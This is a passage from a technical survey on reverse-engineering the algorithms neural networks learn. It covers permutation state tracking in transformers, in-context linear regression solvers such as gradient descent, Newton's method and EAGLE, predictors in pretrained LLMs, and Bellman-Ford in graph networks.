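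Probing is another way to get the same numbers. Probes for $s_t$ at successive layers should succeed at the first 2, 4 and 8 positions under the associative rule, and at the first 2, 3 and 4 under the sequential rule.

The parity-associative algorithm's patching signature depends on whether the corrupted first action has the same parity as the original. If it does, the pattern looks associative. If it doesn't, the early layers have already spread the wrong parity to every position. Restoring the first four positions after layer 2 then repairs the complement but not the parity, so the network should output an arrangement of the wrong parity. Averaging over both kinds of pair produces a plot with a middle region at about half the full recovery.

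| Algorithm | Positions to restore after layers 1, 2, 3 | Positions with a readable state after layers 1, 2, 3 | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | Improves with the state, or never succeeds |
| Constant-depth parallel (two layers, S3) | 1 or 8, 8, 8 | 1, 8, 8 | Succeeds everywhere after an early layer |
| Associative | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 | Improves with the state, or never succeeds |
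| Parity-associative | 2, 4, 8 if parity is unchanged, otherwise 8 throughout | 2, 4, 8 | Succeeds everywhere after an early layer |

The parity-associative row assumes that the network has computed parity before the scan begins. In a real network, computing parity takes a few layers, so the whole pattern appears in later layers.

### Two kinds of trained network

Li and colleagues generated one million different sequences of 100 permutations for S3 and another million for S5. They used 90% for training and kept the rest for analysis. In most of the experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small open language model already trained on general text, to predict the state at every position. They also trained GPT-2 models, other sizes of Pythia and networks with random starting weights.

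The patching results fell into two clusters, one with the associative signature and one with the parity-associative signature. Both appeared on S3 and S5, sometimes in models that differed only in the order of the training data. Every model with an associative probing pattern also had an associative patching pattern, and vice versa. In the parity-associative models, patches in the middle region produced answers of the wrong parity, as expected from that algorithm. No model showed the sequential or constant-depth pattern, although a constant-depth method exists for S3.

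Attention patterns supplied a separate check, since a network that counts odd permutations should have heads that attend to them. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it put significantly more attention on odd permutations than on even ones. The best heads in parity-associative models reached 90% on S3 and 84% on S5, while no head exceeded 6% in the associative models they scored. The attention in associative models formed something like a tree, with widely spaced links in later layers. This is weaker evidence, since the tree had redundant and crossing links even when Li and colleagues kept only the strongest ones. They suspect that several trees overlap.

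The two kinds of model also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured the sequence length at which accuracy dropped below 98%. In associative models, accuracy on the state and accuracy on its parity fell below that threshold at the same length. In parity-associative models, accuracy on parity stayed above it at lengths where accuracy on the full state had already dropped. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative ones. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports a similar split in sorting. Identifying the algorithm therefore has some practical value, because two models that are equally accurate on the training lengths can start to fail at different lengths.

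### An algorithm that no catalog contained

Li and colleagues took the sequential, constant-depth and associative algorithms from earlier work, but they knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative one. A catalog of published algorithms would have lacked it, and the omission would have been easy to miss. The state probe improves at a similar rate in associative and parity-associative models, so a researcher choosing among the three published algorithms would probably have labelled the parity-associative models "associative" and attributed the odd middle region in the patching plots to noise.

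Adding an entry to suit the data is risky because an algorithm can be designed to fit almost any pattern. The parity-associative entry holds up fairly well because it makes several further predictions that are unlikely to all be right by accident, including answers of the wrong parity after patching, heads that attend to odd permutations, and a separate cutoff length for parity.

The entry still needs a rule for comp, and the complement can't be combined on its own. Suppose there are three objects and the complement records only where a block of actions sends the object in first place. Block 1 sends it to second place, and block 2 sends whatever is in first place to third. To combine the two blocks, we need to know where block 2 sends the object in second place, which its complement doesn't record. Block 2's parity determines this. If block 2 is even, it must be a rotation that moves second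 place to first. If it is odd, it must swap first and third place and leave second place alone. A working rule for comp therefore also has to use the parities of the blocks, which a network could get by comparing the running parities at two positions.

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proves the general result behind this example. If a summary of one block can be combined with the summary of any other, it must sort the states into classes such that the class of a product depends only on the classes of its factors. Parity meets this condition, but the location of a single object does not, even though a network that works one step at a time can track it easily because it sees each new action in full.

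This gives researchers another way to tell step-by-step algorithms from block-combining ones, by looking at what a network gets right before it gets everything right. Zhang and Li found that recurrent networks, which update a single state at each step, often went through stages of tracking only some of the objects. On A5, the even permutations of five objects, all six of the recurrent networks they analysed went through a stage where they placed two objects correctly, which left three possible arrangements. To check that the networks used this partial state, the researchers transplanted the few directions that encoded it from one sequence into another. The later predictions followed the transplanted state 90% to 99.9% of the time. In the standard transformers they surveyed, Zhang and Li found only classes that can be combined across blocks. They treat this as an observed difference, not as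 proof that transformers can't do anything else.

They also showed that parity is one case of a broader pattern. In A4, the group of even permutations of four objects, the arrangements fall into three classes of four, and a network can identify the class by counting actions and ignoring their order. A transformer trained from scratch on length-100 sequences picked the right class 99.96% of the time between positions 17 and 100, but the right arrangement only 24.98% of the time, which matches guessing among the four arrangements in the class. Another group, SL(2,3), has three classes of eight, and when transformers picked the right class there, they picked the right member almost exactly one time in eight. A catalog should therefore list parity as an example of the more general method of computing whatever does not depend on order, then working out the rest.

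Many of these transformers never learned to compute the rest of the state. After training, all five of the four-layer networks trained on S5 could track only parity beyond a short opening stretch of the sequence. A scan that combines two blocks per layer can cover only 16 actions in four layers, so these networks were probably too shallow to scan 100 actions. Li and colleagues' Pythia-160M has twelve layers, which is more than enough for such a scan.

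### What the signatures leave open

Li and colleagues say that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient. If a network lacks an algorithm's signature, it is not running that algorithm, at least in the form they describe, but other algorithms may produce the same signature. The evidence against the sequential algorithm is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the associative one.

Prefix patching shows when information about the first action reaches each position, but little about the form of that information. If position 4 collected the first four actions as a list, without composing them, the patching plot would look the same. Probing helps because a linear probe could read the state at position 4, which it could hardly do from a raw list. But Li and colleagues probed only for states and their parities, not for products of blocks in the middle of the sequence, such as $a_5a_6a_7a_8$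 at position 8 after layer 2, which the associative rule also requires.

Testing interior blocks would also distinguish two kinds of scan. For the last of eight positions, the tree-shaped scan in the catalog builds the same products as Hillis-Steele, so neither of the tests above can tell them apart. At position 6, only Hillis-Steele forms the product of actions 3 to 6. An interchange intervention could replace that product with one from another sequence and check whether the later states change according to the rule. The catalog entry contains everything needed to design this experiment. Until someone runs it, we can fairly say that these models resemble an associative scan, but not that they implement Hillis-Steele.

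### Steering a model towards one algorithm

The two kinds of model differ from early in training. Associative models improve on parity and the full state together, while parity-associative models learn parity for all 100 positions before they start to learn the state. Li and colleagues used this difference to classify later models by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, instead of patching and probing each one. The proportions below therefore come from a behavioural test, though they had seen it agree with the internal evidence.

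Architecture and starting weights had the most effect on which algorithm a model learned, and model size had little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

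Li and colleagues could also steer models towards either algorithm by changing what they were trained on first. Randomly initialised networks always became associative if they first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents, which had permutations as words and a few "topics" that made some permutations more common than others. Documents of uniformly random permutations had no such effect. Networks first trained to predict only the parity became parity-associative, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. These experiments support the view that the parity shortcut is a real part of the mechanism, since encouraging it changes the outcome. They also show that a match found in one model may not hold for another with the same architecture and accuracy.

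Starting with short sequences did not help. Li and colleagues expected parity to be less useful on them, so they trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 tokens, then 25, 50 and 100. Two became associative and three parity-associative. All five handled 25 tokens perfectly, but only the associative models did well when training moved to 50.

### One method, or one for each length?

The same scan should work for sequences of many lengths. Sequences of five and eight actions both need three layers, and the first two layers do the same job in each, so training on one length should help with the other.

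Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, found little sign of this. They trained small transformers and recurrent networks on addition modulo m and on S5, in more than 200,000 runs, and estimated the smallest training set that was enough to learn each version of the task. From these they calculated a sharing factor:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n^*}{N_{\text{joint}}^*}$$

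$N_n^*$ is the number of examples needed to learn sequences of length n alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}^*$ is the number needed for one model to learn every length from 2 to L. A κ well above 1 means data from one length helps with the others. A value near 1 suggests a separate solution for each length, and a value below 1 means the lengths interfere with one another. (This κ is unrelated to the parity complement.)

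Recurrent networks scored far above 1 when the training format suited them. Transformers scored around 1 or lower in every format. Their lowest score was 0.28, for addition modulo 5 with the running totals written out after the input, so one model for all lengths needed about three and a half times as much data as separate models combined. The pattern was the same on S5 and in small networks built like Pythia and Llama. The transformers did no better than chance on modular addition sequences twice as long as any in training.

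The two findings do not directly contradict each other. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much data a network needs, without examining its internal computations. Li and colleagues examined the internals of networks trained on 900,000 sequences of length 100. A transformer might need separate training data for each length and still learn a scan once it has enough. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite the scan result and regard it as compatible with theirs, since a parallel method does not involve learning a single update and repeating it.

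There is still some tension, because even a parallel scan reuses its early layers. The tension is greatest in the training format that Li and colleagues used, which has a label at every position. In that format, a model that has learned sequences of length 20 has also learned all shorter ones, because its output at each position cannot depend on later positions. Yet for addition modulo 5, the transformer needed about 9,200 examples when every sequence had length 20, and about two million when the lengths were mixed. Only about one in 19 of the mixed sequences reaches position 20, which might explain a factor of about 19, but the actual factor is more than 200. This suggests that what the transformers learned from the shorter sequences did not transfer well.

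Part of the explanation may be that a transformer's layers do not share weights. A scan applies the same composition rule in every layer, but each layer has to learn that rule separately, and training on short sequences does not teach it to layers that are needed only for long ones. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It found that running the same layers repeatedly can substantially improve state tracking on longer sequences if the operations and positions are suitably represented, and that enlarging a fixed-depth transformer does not help comparably. Accuracy still fell towards chance on much longer sequences.

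Li and colleagues' models most likely learned a scan-like flow of information for the lengths they trained on, without learning a general composition rule that works at any length. In their length tests, accuracy was near-perfect up to roughly the training length and dropped steeply after it, which supports this interpretation. Mozer and colleagues similarly describe the result as a clever solution that depth-limited models find for specific finite lengths. A catalog entry for the scan should therefore separate the claim about which positions exchange information from the claim about whether every layer applies the same rule. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. Patching a model trained on mixed lengths would test the second by showing whether short and long sequences use the same heads.

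### Beyond permutations

The training labels also matter. Li and colleagues gave their models the correct state at every position, which ordinary text almost never provides. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote the S5 task as Python sessions in which variables exchange values and print statements occasionally reveal part of the state. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on sessions of 64 commands. Its accuracy fell quickly as the print statements became rarer, even when each command was a simple swap, and it never learned the version with full permutations. A network that learns a scan under dense supervision may therefore not learn one from realistic data.

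Larger models reading plain English seem to use a different method. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and then asked what one box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether a mentioned object was in the box in question. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%, so the model did not appear to keep an up-to-date record of all the boxes. The box's earlier contents were not readable in earlier layers either, which suggests that the model did not apply the instructions one layer at a time. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

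Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant objects in parallel once the question appears. They suspect their result differs from Li and colleagues' because the text names each object, so a model can look up the answer instead of computing it. When an object is removed, the models attach a tag that suppresses its name everywhere. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new kinds of error, confirmed that the models make them, and partly fixed the problem by cancelling the tag. None of the four candidates for permutations describes this method, so testing only those four on the box task would have missed it.

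## Reading numerical solvers from the weights

Li and colleagues inferred a scan from patches and probes, but they did not derive its composition rule from the parameters. Researchers have come closer to doing that with transformers that solve linear equations. The candidates come from numerical analysis, the study of how to compute approximate answers efficiently. (One account of networks trained on modular addition, in which they carry out a kind of numerical integration, draws on the same field.)

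The usual task is in-context regression. A prompt might contain the pairs (2, 6) and (5, 15), followed by the input 4. The right answer is 12 because each output is three times its input. The next prompt uses a different multiplier, so the network cannot store the rule in its weights and has to work it out from the examples. This is in-context learning, in which the network adapts to examples in the prompt while its parameters stay fixed. In most experiments, each input is a vector x of perhaps 20 numbers, and the output is a weighted sum w · x with hidden coefficients w. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that linear regression is useful here because the best answers and several methods of computing them are already known, so one can ask precisely which method a network uses.

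If X holds the example inputs as rows and y lists the outputs, the exact solution is

$$\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Attention can multiply and add, but it has no direct way to invert a matrix. Iterative methods instead repeat multiplications and additions until the answer is close enough, which suits a stack of layers.

### The case for gradient descent

Gradient descent starts from a guess for w and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. If the first guess is zero, one step of size η on n examples gives the following prediction for a query $x_q$:

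$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

This sum is close to what attention computes. Linear attention uses the raw scores, without the softmax that makes them sum to one. If the query is $x_q$, the keys are the $x_i$ and the values are the $y_i$, a linear attention head outputs this sum, up to a constant.

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues constructed a linear attention layer that carries out one step of gradient descent, and found that a trained one-layer network closely matched it. Around the same time, Akyürek and colleagues proved that transformers can carry out gradient descent on regression problems. These constructions showed that transformers can implement gradient descent, but not that training should lead to it. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), Ahn, Cheng and colleagues proved that the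 parameters that minimize the training loss for a single layer of linear attention carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent.

Preconditioning rescales a problem so that progress is similar in every direction. Without it, the step size has to be small enough for the direction in which the inputs vary most, and the other directions converge slowly. In the optimal layer, the step along a direction with variance $\lambda_i$ is proportional to

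$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With many examples, this is close to $1/\lambda_i$, which evens out the differences in variance between directions. With few examples, the second term matters more and makes the steps smaller. The weights store the variances of the training distribution, so this solver is tailored to the data it was trained on.

The results for deeper networks are weaker. Ahn and colleagues found parameter settings that correspond to several preconditioned steps and at which the training loss is flat. They did not prove that training reaches these settings, but three-layer networks showed the predicted structure in experiments. One of the settings corresponds to GD++, a method that von Oswald and colleagues had observed in trained networks. It takes gradient steps while transforming the data so that later steps work better.

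### Telling solvers apart by their speed

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proposed a rival. Iterative Newton, a method from the 1930s, keeps an estimate M of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$ and improves it with the rule

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

The scalar case shows how it differs from gradient descent. Suppose S is a single number s, and let e = 1 − sM be the relative error of the estimate. Substituting the rule gives

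$$1 - s(2M - sM^2) = (1 - sM)^2$$

so each step squares the error. Gradient descent multiplies the error by a fixed factor instead, say 0.9. Both methods start here from an error of 0.9.

| Steps | Error, Newton | Error, gradient descent | Gradient steps needed to match Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.53 | 31 |
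| 7 | 0.0000014 | 0.43 | 127 |

With only one number to find, a better step size would let gradient descent finish in one step. With many directions, the steepest one limits the step size, so the error along the shallow ones is multiplied by something like 0.9 at each step.

The last column gives a pattern to look for in a network. If every layer performs a fixed number of Newton steps, the number of Newton steps that best matches each layer should rise linearly with depth, while the best-matching number of gradient steps should roughly double with each Newton step. Fu and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 12-layer GPT-2 model trained on 20-dimensional problems with up to 40 examples. They fitted a new readout to every layer to get its current prediction, then compared the pattern of errors with that of each algorithm after different numbers of steps. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer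 made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

The gap widened on harder data, in which Fu and colleagues gave half of the directions 100 times the variance of the other half. They chose new directions for every prompt so that no stored preconditioner would work. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as on easy data.

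Plain gradient descent at one step per layer therefore looks very unlikely for this network. The evidence for Newton's method specifically is much weaker. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, and BFGS, another such method, also gave a straight line. They prove that a transformer can run iterative Newton, but their construction uses k + 8 layers for k iterations, so 21 iterations would take 29 layers. The trained network had 12, so it doesn't use that construction.

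*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that makes the ambiguity worse. The order-n method raises the error to the power n at each step, and iterative Newton is the order-two method. Three Newton steps raise the error to the eighth power, as does one step of the order-eight method. Starting from the same estimate, both produce the same matrix, so comparing one layer with the next cannot distinguish them. Giannou and colleagues also found that trained transformers did better than Newton in the first few layers, which counts against an exact match.

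A comparison of average errors can also mislead because different algorithms can have similar errors. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same task, and its error was similar to that of five Newton iterations. But the LSTM fitted recent examples better than early ones, as a method that processes examples one at a time would. Five Newton iterations treat all examples alike, so this second measurement ruled out the match that the similar errors had suggested.

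### Filling in a missing block

All of this is behavioural evidence, apart from the refitted readouts, which are a kind of probe. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, went to the weights. They trained transformers to complete matrices of the form

$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} A & C \\ B & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

where the zero hides a block D that the network must reconstruct. The full matrix has low rank, which means that its rows and columns depend on one another closely enough to determine the missing part. Regression is a special case. The columns of A are then the example inputs, B holds their outputs, C is the query and D is the answer. If each block is a single number, with A = 2, B = 6 and C = 4, then D is 12. In general, the standard estimate is

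$$\hat D = W_* C, \qquad W_* = BA^\top (AA^\top)^{\dagger}$$

where the dagger marks a generalised inverse.

The visible block A was 18 by 18, and the hidden block was 2 by 2. The matrices had rank 10 and a condition number of around 1,000. The condition number is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest non-zero one. A singular value measures how much the matrix stretches a particular direction. Half the matrices had added noise. Each network trained for 20,000 steps on batches of 1,024 new matrices, with the error on D as its only feedback.

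Lutz and colleagues trained linear-attention networks without MLPs in three computing regimes. In the unconstrained regime, attention had its full width. In the computation-limited regime, the queries and keys had only five dimensions. In the distributed regime, they divided the columns of A and B among several imaginary machines and gave each machine one attention head, which computed attention only on that machine's data. They did not restrict what the heads could send each other.

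### From weights to an update rule

Queries and keys affect a linear attention layer only through the product of their weight matrices, $W_{QK}$, and values and output projections only through the product $W_{VP}$. Lutz and colleagues simplified these two products in steps, checking after each that the network still worked. They first pruned the attention heads from eight to one per layer, which had little effect on the error. They then set small weights to zero and clustered the rest, leaving two distinct values in $W_{QK}$ and three in $W_{VP}$. Finally, they tested whether the resulting matrices were sparse, random or low-rank, and looked for a pattern in how the remaining values changed across layers.

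In the unconstrained networks, both products turned out to be nearly diagonal:

$$W_{QK} \approx \begin{bmatrix} \alpha_1 I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{VP} \approx \begin{bmatrix} \alpha_2 I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha_3 I \end{bmatrix}$$

Three numbers per layer are then enough to describe what the layer does. The attention scores are $Z W_{QK} Z^\top$, and a mask prevents the network from reading the rows that contain B and the missing block as a source. What remains of the scores is $\alpha_1 AA^\top$ for the upper rows and $\alpha_1 BA^\top$ for the lower ones. Multiplying these by the upper rows of $Z W_{VP}$, which are $\alpha_2 A$ and $\alpha_3 C$, gives the amount that the layer adds to Z:

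$$\begin{bmatrix} \alpha_1\alpha_2\, AA^\top A & \alpha_1\alpha_3\, AA^\top C \\ \alpha_1\alpha_2\, BA^\top A & \alpha_1\alpha_3\, BA^\top C \end{bmatrix}$$

In every layer, the two products of scalars had a nearly constant size relative to $\rho = 1/\lVert A\rVert^2$, where $\lVert A\rVert$ is the largest singular value of the current A. Calling the two constants η and γ gives the update that Lutz and colleagues named EAGLE:

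$$\begin{aligned} A' &= A - \eta\rho\, AA^\top A, & \quad C' &= C - \gamma\rho\, AA^\top C,\\ B' &= B - \eta\rho\, BA^\top A, & \quad D' &= D + \gamma\rho\, BA^\top C \end{aligned}$$

(The published pseudocode has a minus sign in the last equation and the proofs have a plus. With the plus, D converges to the missing block, and with the minus, to its negative.)

The rule works because its updates preserve two relations. When the data are noiseless, $B = W_* A$, and the updates to A and B keep this true. The updates to C and D keep $D + W_* C$ at its starting value, $W_* C_0$, where $C_0$ is the original C. This value is the answer, and as the layers shrink C towards zero, all of it ends up in D. For example, if A = 2, B = 6 and C = 4, then $W_*$ is 3 and D starts at 0. A step that halves C to 2 raises D to 6, so D + 3C stays at 12.

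The same update appeared in the other two regimes with small additions. In the distributed networks, each machine ran it on its own columns and sent the others only its changes to C and D, although training did not penalise sending more. In the computation-limited networks, the weights contained what looked like a random sketch, a projection that compresses the columns of A and B before the update. Lutz and colleagues identified it by comparing the eigenvalues and entries of the learned block with those of random projections. This part of the match is only statistical, because they recognised a type of matrix and did not derive a particular one.

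To check the result, they ran the extracted rule alongside the trained networks and compared the entire matrix Z after each layer. This is a demanding test because it covers every intermediate value. Averaged over ten training seeds, the largest mean squared difference at any layer was 5.3 in 10,000 for the unconstrained networks, 1.4 in 10,000 for the distributed ones and 0.14 in 10,000 for the computation-limited ones. These differences are small, but the networks' mean squared error on the missing block was only about 10 in 10,000, so the rule doesn't capture everything that affects accuracy.

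The published version of EAGLE sets α by measuring the largest singular value of each input matrix. A network with fixed weights cannot do this, and these networks instead scaled their updates by roughly the largest value seen in a training batch. The learned constants were about 1 for η and 1.9 for γ. For a matrix that reaches the assumed maximum, the update would then erase the largest singular value of A in the first layer. The matching part of C would stay at about −0.9 times its original size, and D would miss that part of the answer. Lutz and colleagues saw occasional spikes in the training loss, which they attribute to matrices with unusually large singular values. A catalog should list this failure under the network's version of the algorithm but not under the published version.

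Most of the wider testing was done on the published version. Lutz and colleagues ran it on matrices with up to 1,920 rows and condition numbers from 100 to 100,000, including heavy-tailed, correlated, sparse and clustered data. At a condition number of 10,000, it needed about a hundredth as many iterations as conjugate gradient, a standard solver, though each iteration requires more computation. They did not test numerical stability above a condition number of 100 million. These results show that EAGLE is a good solver over a wide range, but they provide little evidence about whether the networks, which handled matrices of about 20 by 20, would behave like EAGLE across that range.

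### A known algorithm or a new one?

The update to A is very close to a classical method. Lutz and colleagues prove fast convergence for η = 1/3 and γ = 1. With that η, and with A rescaled after every step so that its largest singular value is 1, the update becomes

$$\bar A' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(3I - \bar A\bar A^\top)\,\bar A$$

which is a Newton-Schulz iteration. It belongs to the same family as the iterative Newton method that Fu and colleagues used, but it pushes all the non-zero singular values of A towards 1 instead of computing an inverse. A singular value r changes to (3r − r³)/2 at each step. Starting from 0.1, it goes to 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998. Once all the singular values are nearly equal, the equations are easy to solve in any direction. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the condition number, as it does for iterative Newton.

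The trained networks did not use these constants or rescale A in this way, so the identity holds for an idealised version of what they compute. The whole update is GD++, which von Oswald and colleagues had already found in the case where the missing block is a single number and interpreted as preconditioned gradient descent. Lutz and colleagues reject that interpretation because gradient descent adjusts a parameter, and the network received no indication that a parameter W existed. They also object that the earlier account has a conditioning phase followed by a gradient step, whereas the networks mix the two in every layer.

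The first objection is weaker than it looks. In an appendix, Lutz and colleagues rewrite their method so that it estimates W directly:

$$W' = W + \gamma\rho\,(B - WA)\,A^\top$$

This is a gradient step for fitting $WA = B$, on data that the previous layers have improved. $WC_0$ equals EAGLE's D after every step, so no measurement of the predictions could favour one description over the other. We can tell from the weights that the network stores the transformed data and a running answer, with no separate estimate of W. The procedure could still be called either Newton-Schulz conditioning with a prediction attached or gradient descent on data that keep changing.

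A catalog with separate entries for gradient descent and iterative Newton would have been only moderately useful here. EAGLE's convergence speed would have matched the Newton entry, but a researcher who then searched the activations for that entry's main intermediate value, the estimated inverse M, would not have found it, because EAGLE never computes it. The better description combines parts of two entries, and it came from reading the weights. Lutz and colleagues built on GD++ by extending it to larger blocks, adding distributed and compressed versions, and proving convergence.

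Other recent work also suggests that familiar labels need checking. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) found that a linear-attention transformer trained on a simple regression task mainly learned to approximate the exact formula, not the steps of gradient descent. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that was trained to imitate ordinary gradient descent on a classification problem but learned a normalised version. Knowing which algorithm supplied the training targets was therefore not enough to identify the one the transformer learned.

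Some networks contain a known solver because their designers put it there. In *Learning to Discover Iterative Spectral Algorithms*, Liu, Balabanov and colleagues (2026) designed a network around a numerical recurrence and trained it to output the recurrence's coefficients. Some of the learned coefficients gave polynomials that behave like the Chebyshev polynomials of classical approximation theory.

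### Does it carry over to softmax attention?

EAGLE's derivation depends heavily on linear attention. Without a softmax, a layer is a polynomial in its inputs, and a researcher can multiply out the matrices by hand. Almost all language models use softmax attention and also have MLPs.

Part of the same group later extracted an update from softmax networks. In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained attention-only transformers on systems of 15 equations in 15 unknowns. Each layer applied random rotations to the data before attention and reversed them afterwards. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the solution, so a network trained this way gains little from methods that depend on particular coordinates. Both weight products again came close to multiples of the identity matrix, leaving two numbers per layer. Replacing the learned products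 with those two numbers gave predictions that closely matched the original ones (R² above 0.98).

The networks' errors did not follow the pattern of gradient descent or conjugate gradient. Instead, the layers improved the conditioning of the equations, lowering the median condition number of $XX^\top$ from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. The broad strategy therefore resembles EAGLE's, although the update has a different form. The researchers used this update to develop a new preconditioning algorithm called RAPID, which improved the conditioning of all 31 matrices they tested from a public collection. RAPID, which no catalog could have listed, differs from what the network runs. It replaces softmax attention with a rule that picks the smallest off-diagonal entry in each row, and it uses a faster kind of random mixing.

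This only partly answers the objection about softmax, because the network that the researchers trained and analysed includes the rotations. They push the weights towards a form that treats all directions alike, which also makes the weights readable. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026), which introduced the technique for classification tasks, compared its symmetrised network with an ordinary transformer. The two networks agreed in their predictions, in their response to changes in the query and in which examples influenced them most. This is good behavioural evidence that they follow the same rule, but the weight-level match covers only the symmetrised network.

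### Pretrained language models

Nobody trains ChatGPT or Claude on millions of regression problems, so these models may learn from examples in some other way. Early evidence was mixed. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that attention can be written in a form that resembles a gradient update. They also found that, on real language tasks, giving GPT models examples in the prompt changed their behaviour in several of the same ways as fine-tuning them on those examples.

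Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the experiments supporting the connection used models trained specifically to learn from examples, and that the hand-built weights in the proofs had properties that real models lack. In LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta, in-context examples and gradient descent changed the output probabilities differently. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. Neither comparison involved looking for a solver's intermediate values inside the model.

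In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open language models of up to 8 billion parameters sequences of symbols from 75 hidden Markov models. These are random processes with an unseen state that changes at each step and influences which symbol appears. To predict the next symbol well, a language model has to infer the process from the sequence. The researchers compared the language models' predictions with those of known prediction algorithms. No algorithm matched them throughout, but three classes came close enough to test further. The researchers also showed that a transformer could implement all three, so none could be ruled out as infeasible.

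The researchers then studied Qwen-3-1.7B, a model from Alibaba. They trained probes to read each algorithm's running prediction or estimated state from the main directions of variation in the activations, then swapped those values between sequences to see whether the output changed accordingly. On processes where the latest symbol nearly reveals the hidden state, swapping the prediction of a bigram rule, which uses only that symbol, changed the output about as effectively as swapping the ideal estimate. On processes that require evidence from many symbols, the bigram prediction was still easy to read, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the values of a predictor that combines the last few symbols had the strongest effect across both kinds of process.

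OLMo-2-1B, another open model, showed the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. A probe recovered the ideal estimate of the hidden state with high accuracy, but replacing the whole activation vector at the same place did not change the output as that estimate predicted. A researcher who relied only on the probe would have reported a match with the textbook entry for ideal inference.

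Dai, Gao and colleagues conclude that the models learn approximations resembling gradient descent over a short window of symbols. Their evidence is better for the short window than for gradient descent. The swaps changed the predictor's output at a given position, but they only probed for the weights that gradient descent would have been adjusting. The probe recovered those weights with fairly low error in the early and late layers. Testing the learning rule itself would require intervening on the weights and checking whether later predictions change as a gradient step implies.

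## Graph search and shortest paths: textbook algorithms, variants and shortcuts

Graph problems are a good place to look for known algorithms in neural networks, since algorithms textbooks cover several ways to search a graph. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, which may have weights such as distances. Researchers have examined neural networks that find shortest paths, follow chains of links, search trees and plan moves in a puzzle game. The closest match to a textbook algorithm came from a network whose design allowed few alternatives.

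### Bellman-Ford in ten parameters

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. It first assigns the source a distance of 0 and every other node a very large distance. In each round, every node v then updates its distance:

$$d_v^{(\ell+1)} = \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \left\{ d_u^{(\ell)} + w_{uv} \right\}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(v)$ contains v and its neighbours, and $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge between u and v (zero from a node to itself). Suppose the source S has an edge of weight 4 to A and one of weight 1 to B, and an edge of weight 2 joins B to A. After one round, A has distance 4 and B has distance 1. In the second round, A's distance drops to 3 because the route through B is shorter. All nodes update at the same time, so the depth is the number of rounds.

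He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, looked for this algorithm in a graph neural network, which keeps a vector for each node and updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Each layer of their network computes

$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = f_{\mathrm{Up}}\left(h_v^{(\ell)},\; \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} f_{\mathrm{Agg}}\left(h_u^{(\ell)}, w_{uv}\right)\right)$$

where $f_{\mathrm{Agg}}$ and $f_{\mathrm{Up}}$ are small MLPs with their own parameters in each layer. The layer carries out a round of Bellman-Ford if $f_{\mathrm{Agg}}$ adds its two inputs and $f_{\mathrm{Up}}$ passes on the result. The network had two layers, for two rounds. He and colleagues trained it on a few graphs of at most six nodes, with a penalty on the size of the parameters that pushes unnecessary ones towards zero. They tested it on 300 graphs with up to 200 nodes.

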